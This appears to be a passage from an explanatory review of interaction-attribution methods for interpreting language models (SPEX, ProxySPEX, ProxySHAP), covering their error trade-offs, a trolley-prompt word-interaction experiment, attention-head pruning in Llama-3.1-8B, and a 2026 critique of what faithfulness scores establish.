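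If the learner uses m independent masks to correct all N coefficients on sets up to some size, the correction adds noise that totals about N/m times the residual's mean square. The correction therefore helps only if more than a fraction N/m of the residual's weight lies on those sets. With 75 parts and 3,700 masks, that fraction is 76% for sets of up to two parts. For sets of up to three, the added noise is 19 times the residual's weight, so the correction can only increase the error.

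In experiments by Thies and colleagues, the correction likewise improved estimates for single inputs, helped with pairs in small problems and often made estimates of larger interactions worse. For interactions of up to k inputs, they recommend it when there are fewer than 30 inputs or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of these comparisons measure error against exact interactions, which a faithfulness score cannot do. But for general models, exact values require a full table of f, which the researchers computed only for up to 25 inputs.

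### From the masked-model function to the network

Even a perfect list of coefficients describes one prompt, divided into parts in one way, with one replacement for the masked parts and one score. It doesn't predict what the network does on a different prompt or determine how the network computes its output. One network might store the selector's eight outputs in a table while another tests x₁ and then copies x₂ or x₃, and both have the same four coefficients. *ProxySPEX* similarly says that the method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, while research on the network's internal mechanisms has to explain how the model uses them.

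An experiment on a modified trolley problem replaced words instead of masking them. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" alone with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports the claim that the model was responding to the wording of the famous puzzle, because synonyms leave the prompt readable and masks do not. However, the experiment used a single prompt, and Butler and colleagues do not describe a control in which they replaced four other words.

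ProxySPEX can also take parts of the network as its inputs. One experiment used the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each input switching one head on or off. Attention heads pass information between positions in the text. The score was accuracy on 120 US history questions. After 5,000 runs, ProxySPEX selected which heads to keep, and the pruned models did better on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned using a linear model or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions accounted for more of the spectrum in the later layers. The coefficients describe the network's components directly, but only for one task and with about half of the 96 heads switched off.

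Modeling interactions is not always worth the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear method for finding the heads a model needs for arithmetic word problems. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, it did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. The comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because its own experiments used ten times as many runs.

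### The November 2026 critique

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, question what a high faithfulness score establishes for the people who use an explanation. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy and relevance up to predictions that new experiments confirm. They rate SPEX "partial" on accuracy and relevance, expert review, and transfer to other settings, and "unaddressed" on experimental confirmation and on whether different users would understand its output in the same way.

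Their main objection is a "semantic gap". A coefficient on a set of words is a precise statement about f, but a researcher can't easily match it to a step of reasoning. The HotpotQA experiment illustrates the problem. Kang and colleagues checked the ten strongest interactions against the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer, and SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than competing methods. But the annotators listed the sentences without saying how they combine. A single marked sentence gets full credit on this measure, so a good score shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences but is weak evidence that the interactions are right.

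Bin Yu also coauthored both explainers, so the critique is partly a self-assessment. Sanchez and Yu give their best grades to iterative random forests, another method Yu helped develop, which inspired their grading scheme. They describe their assessment of SPEX as a brief demonstration and base it on HotpotQA, so it does not discuss the trolley experiment, in which the researchers acted on an interaction and changed the model's answers. Yu's SPEX coauthors do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.
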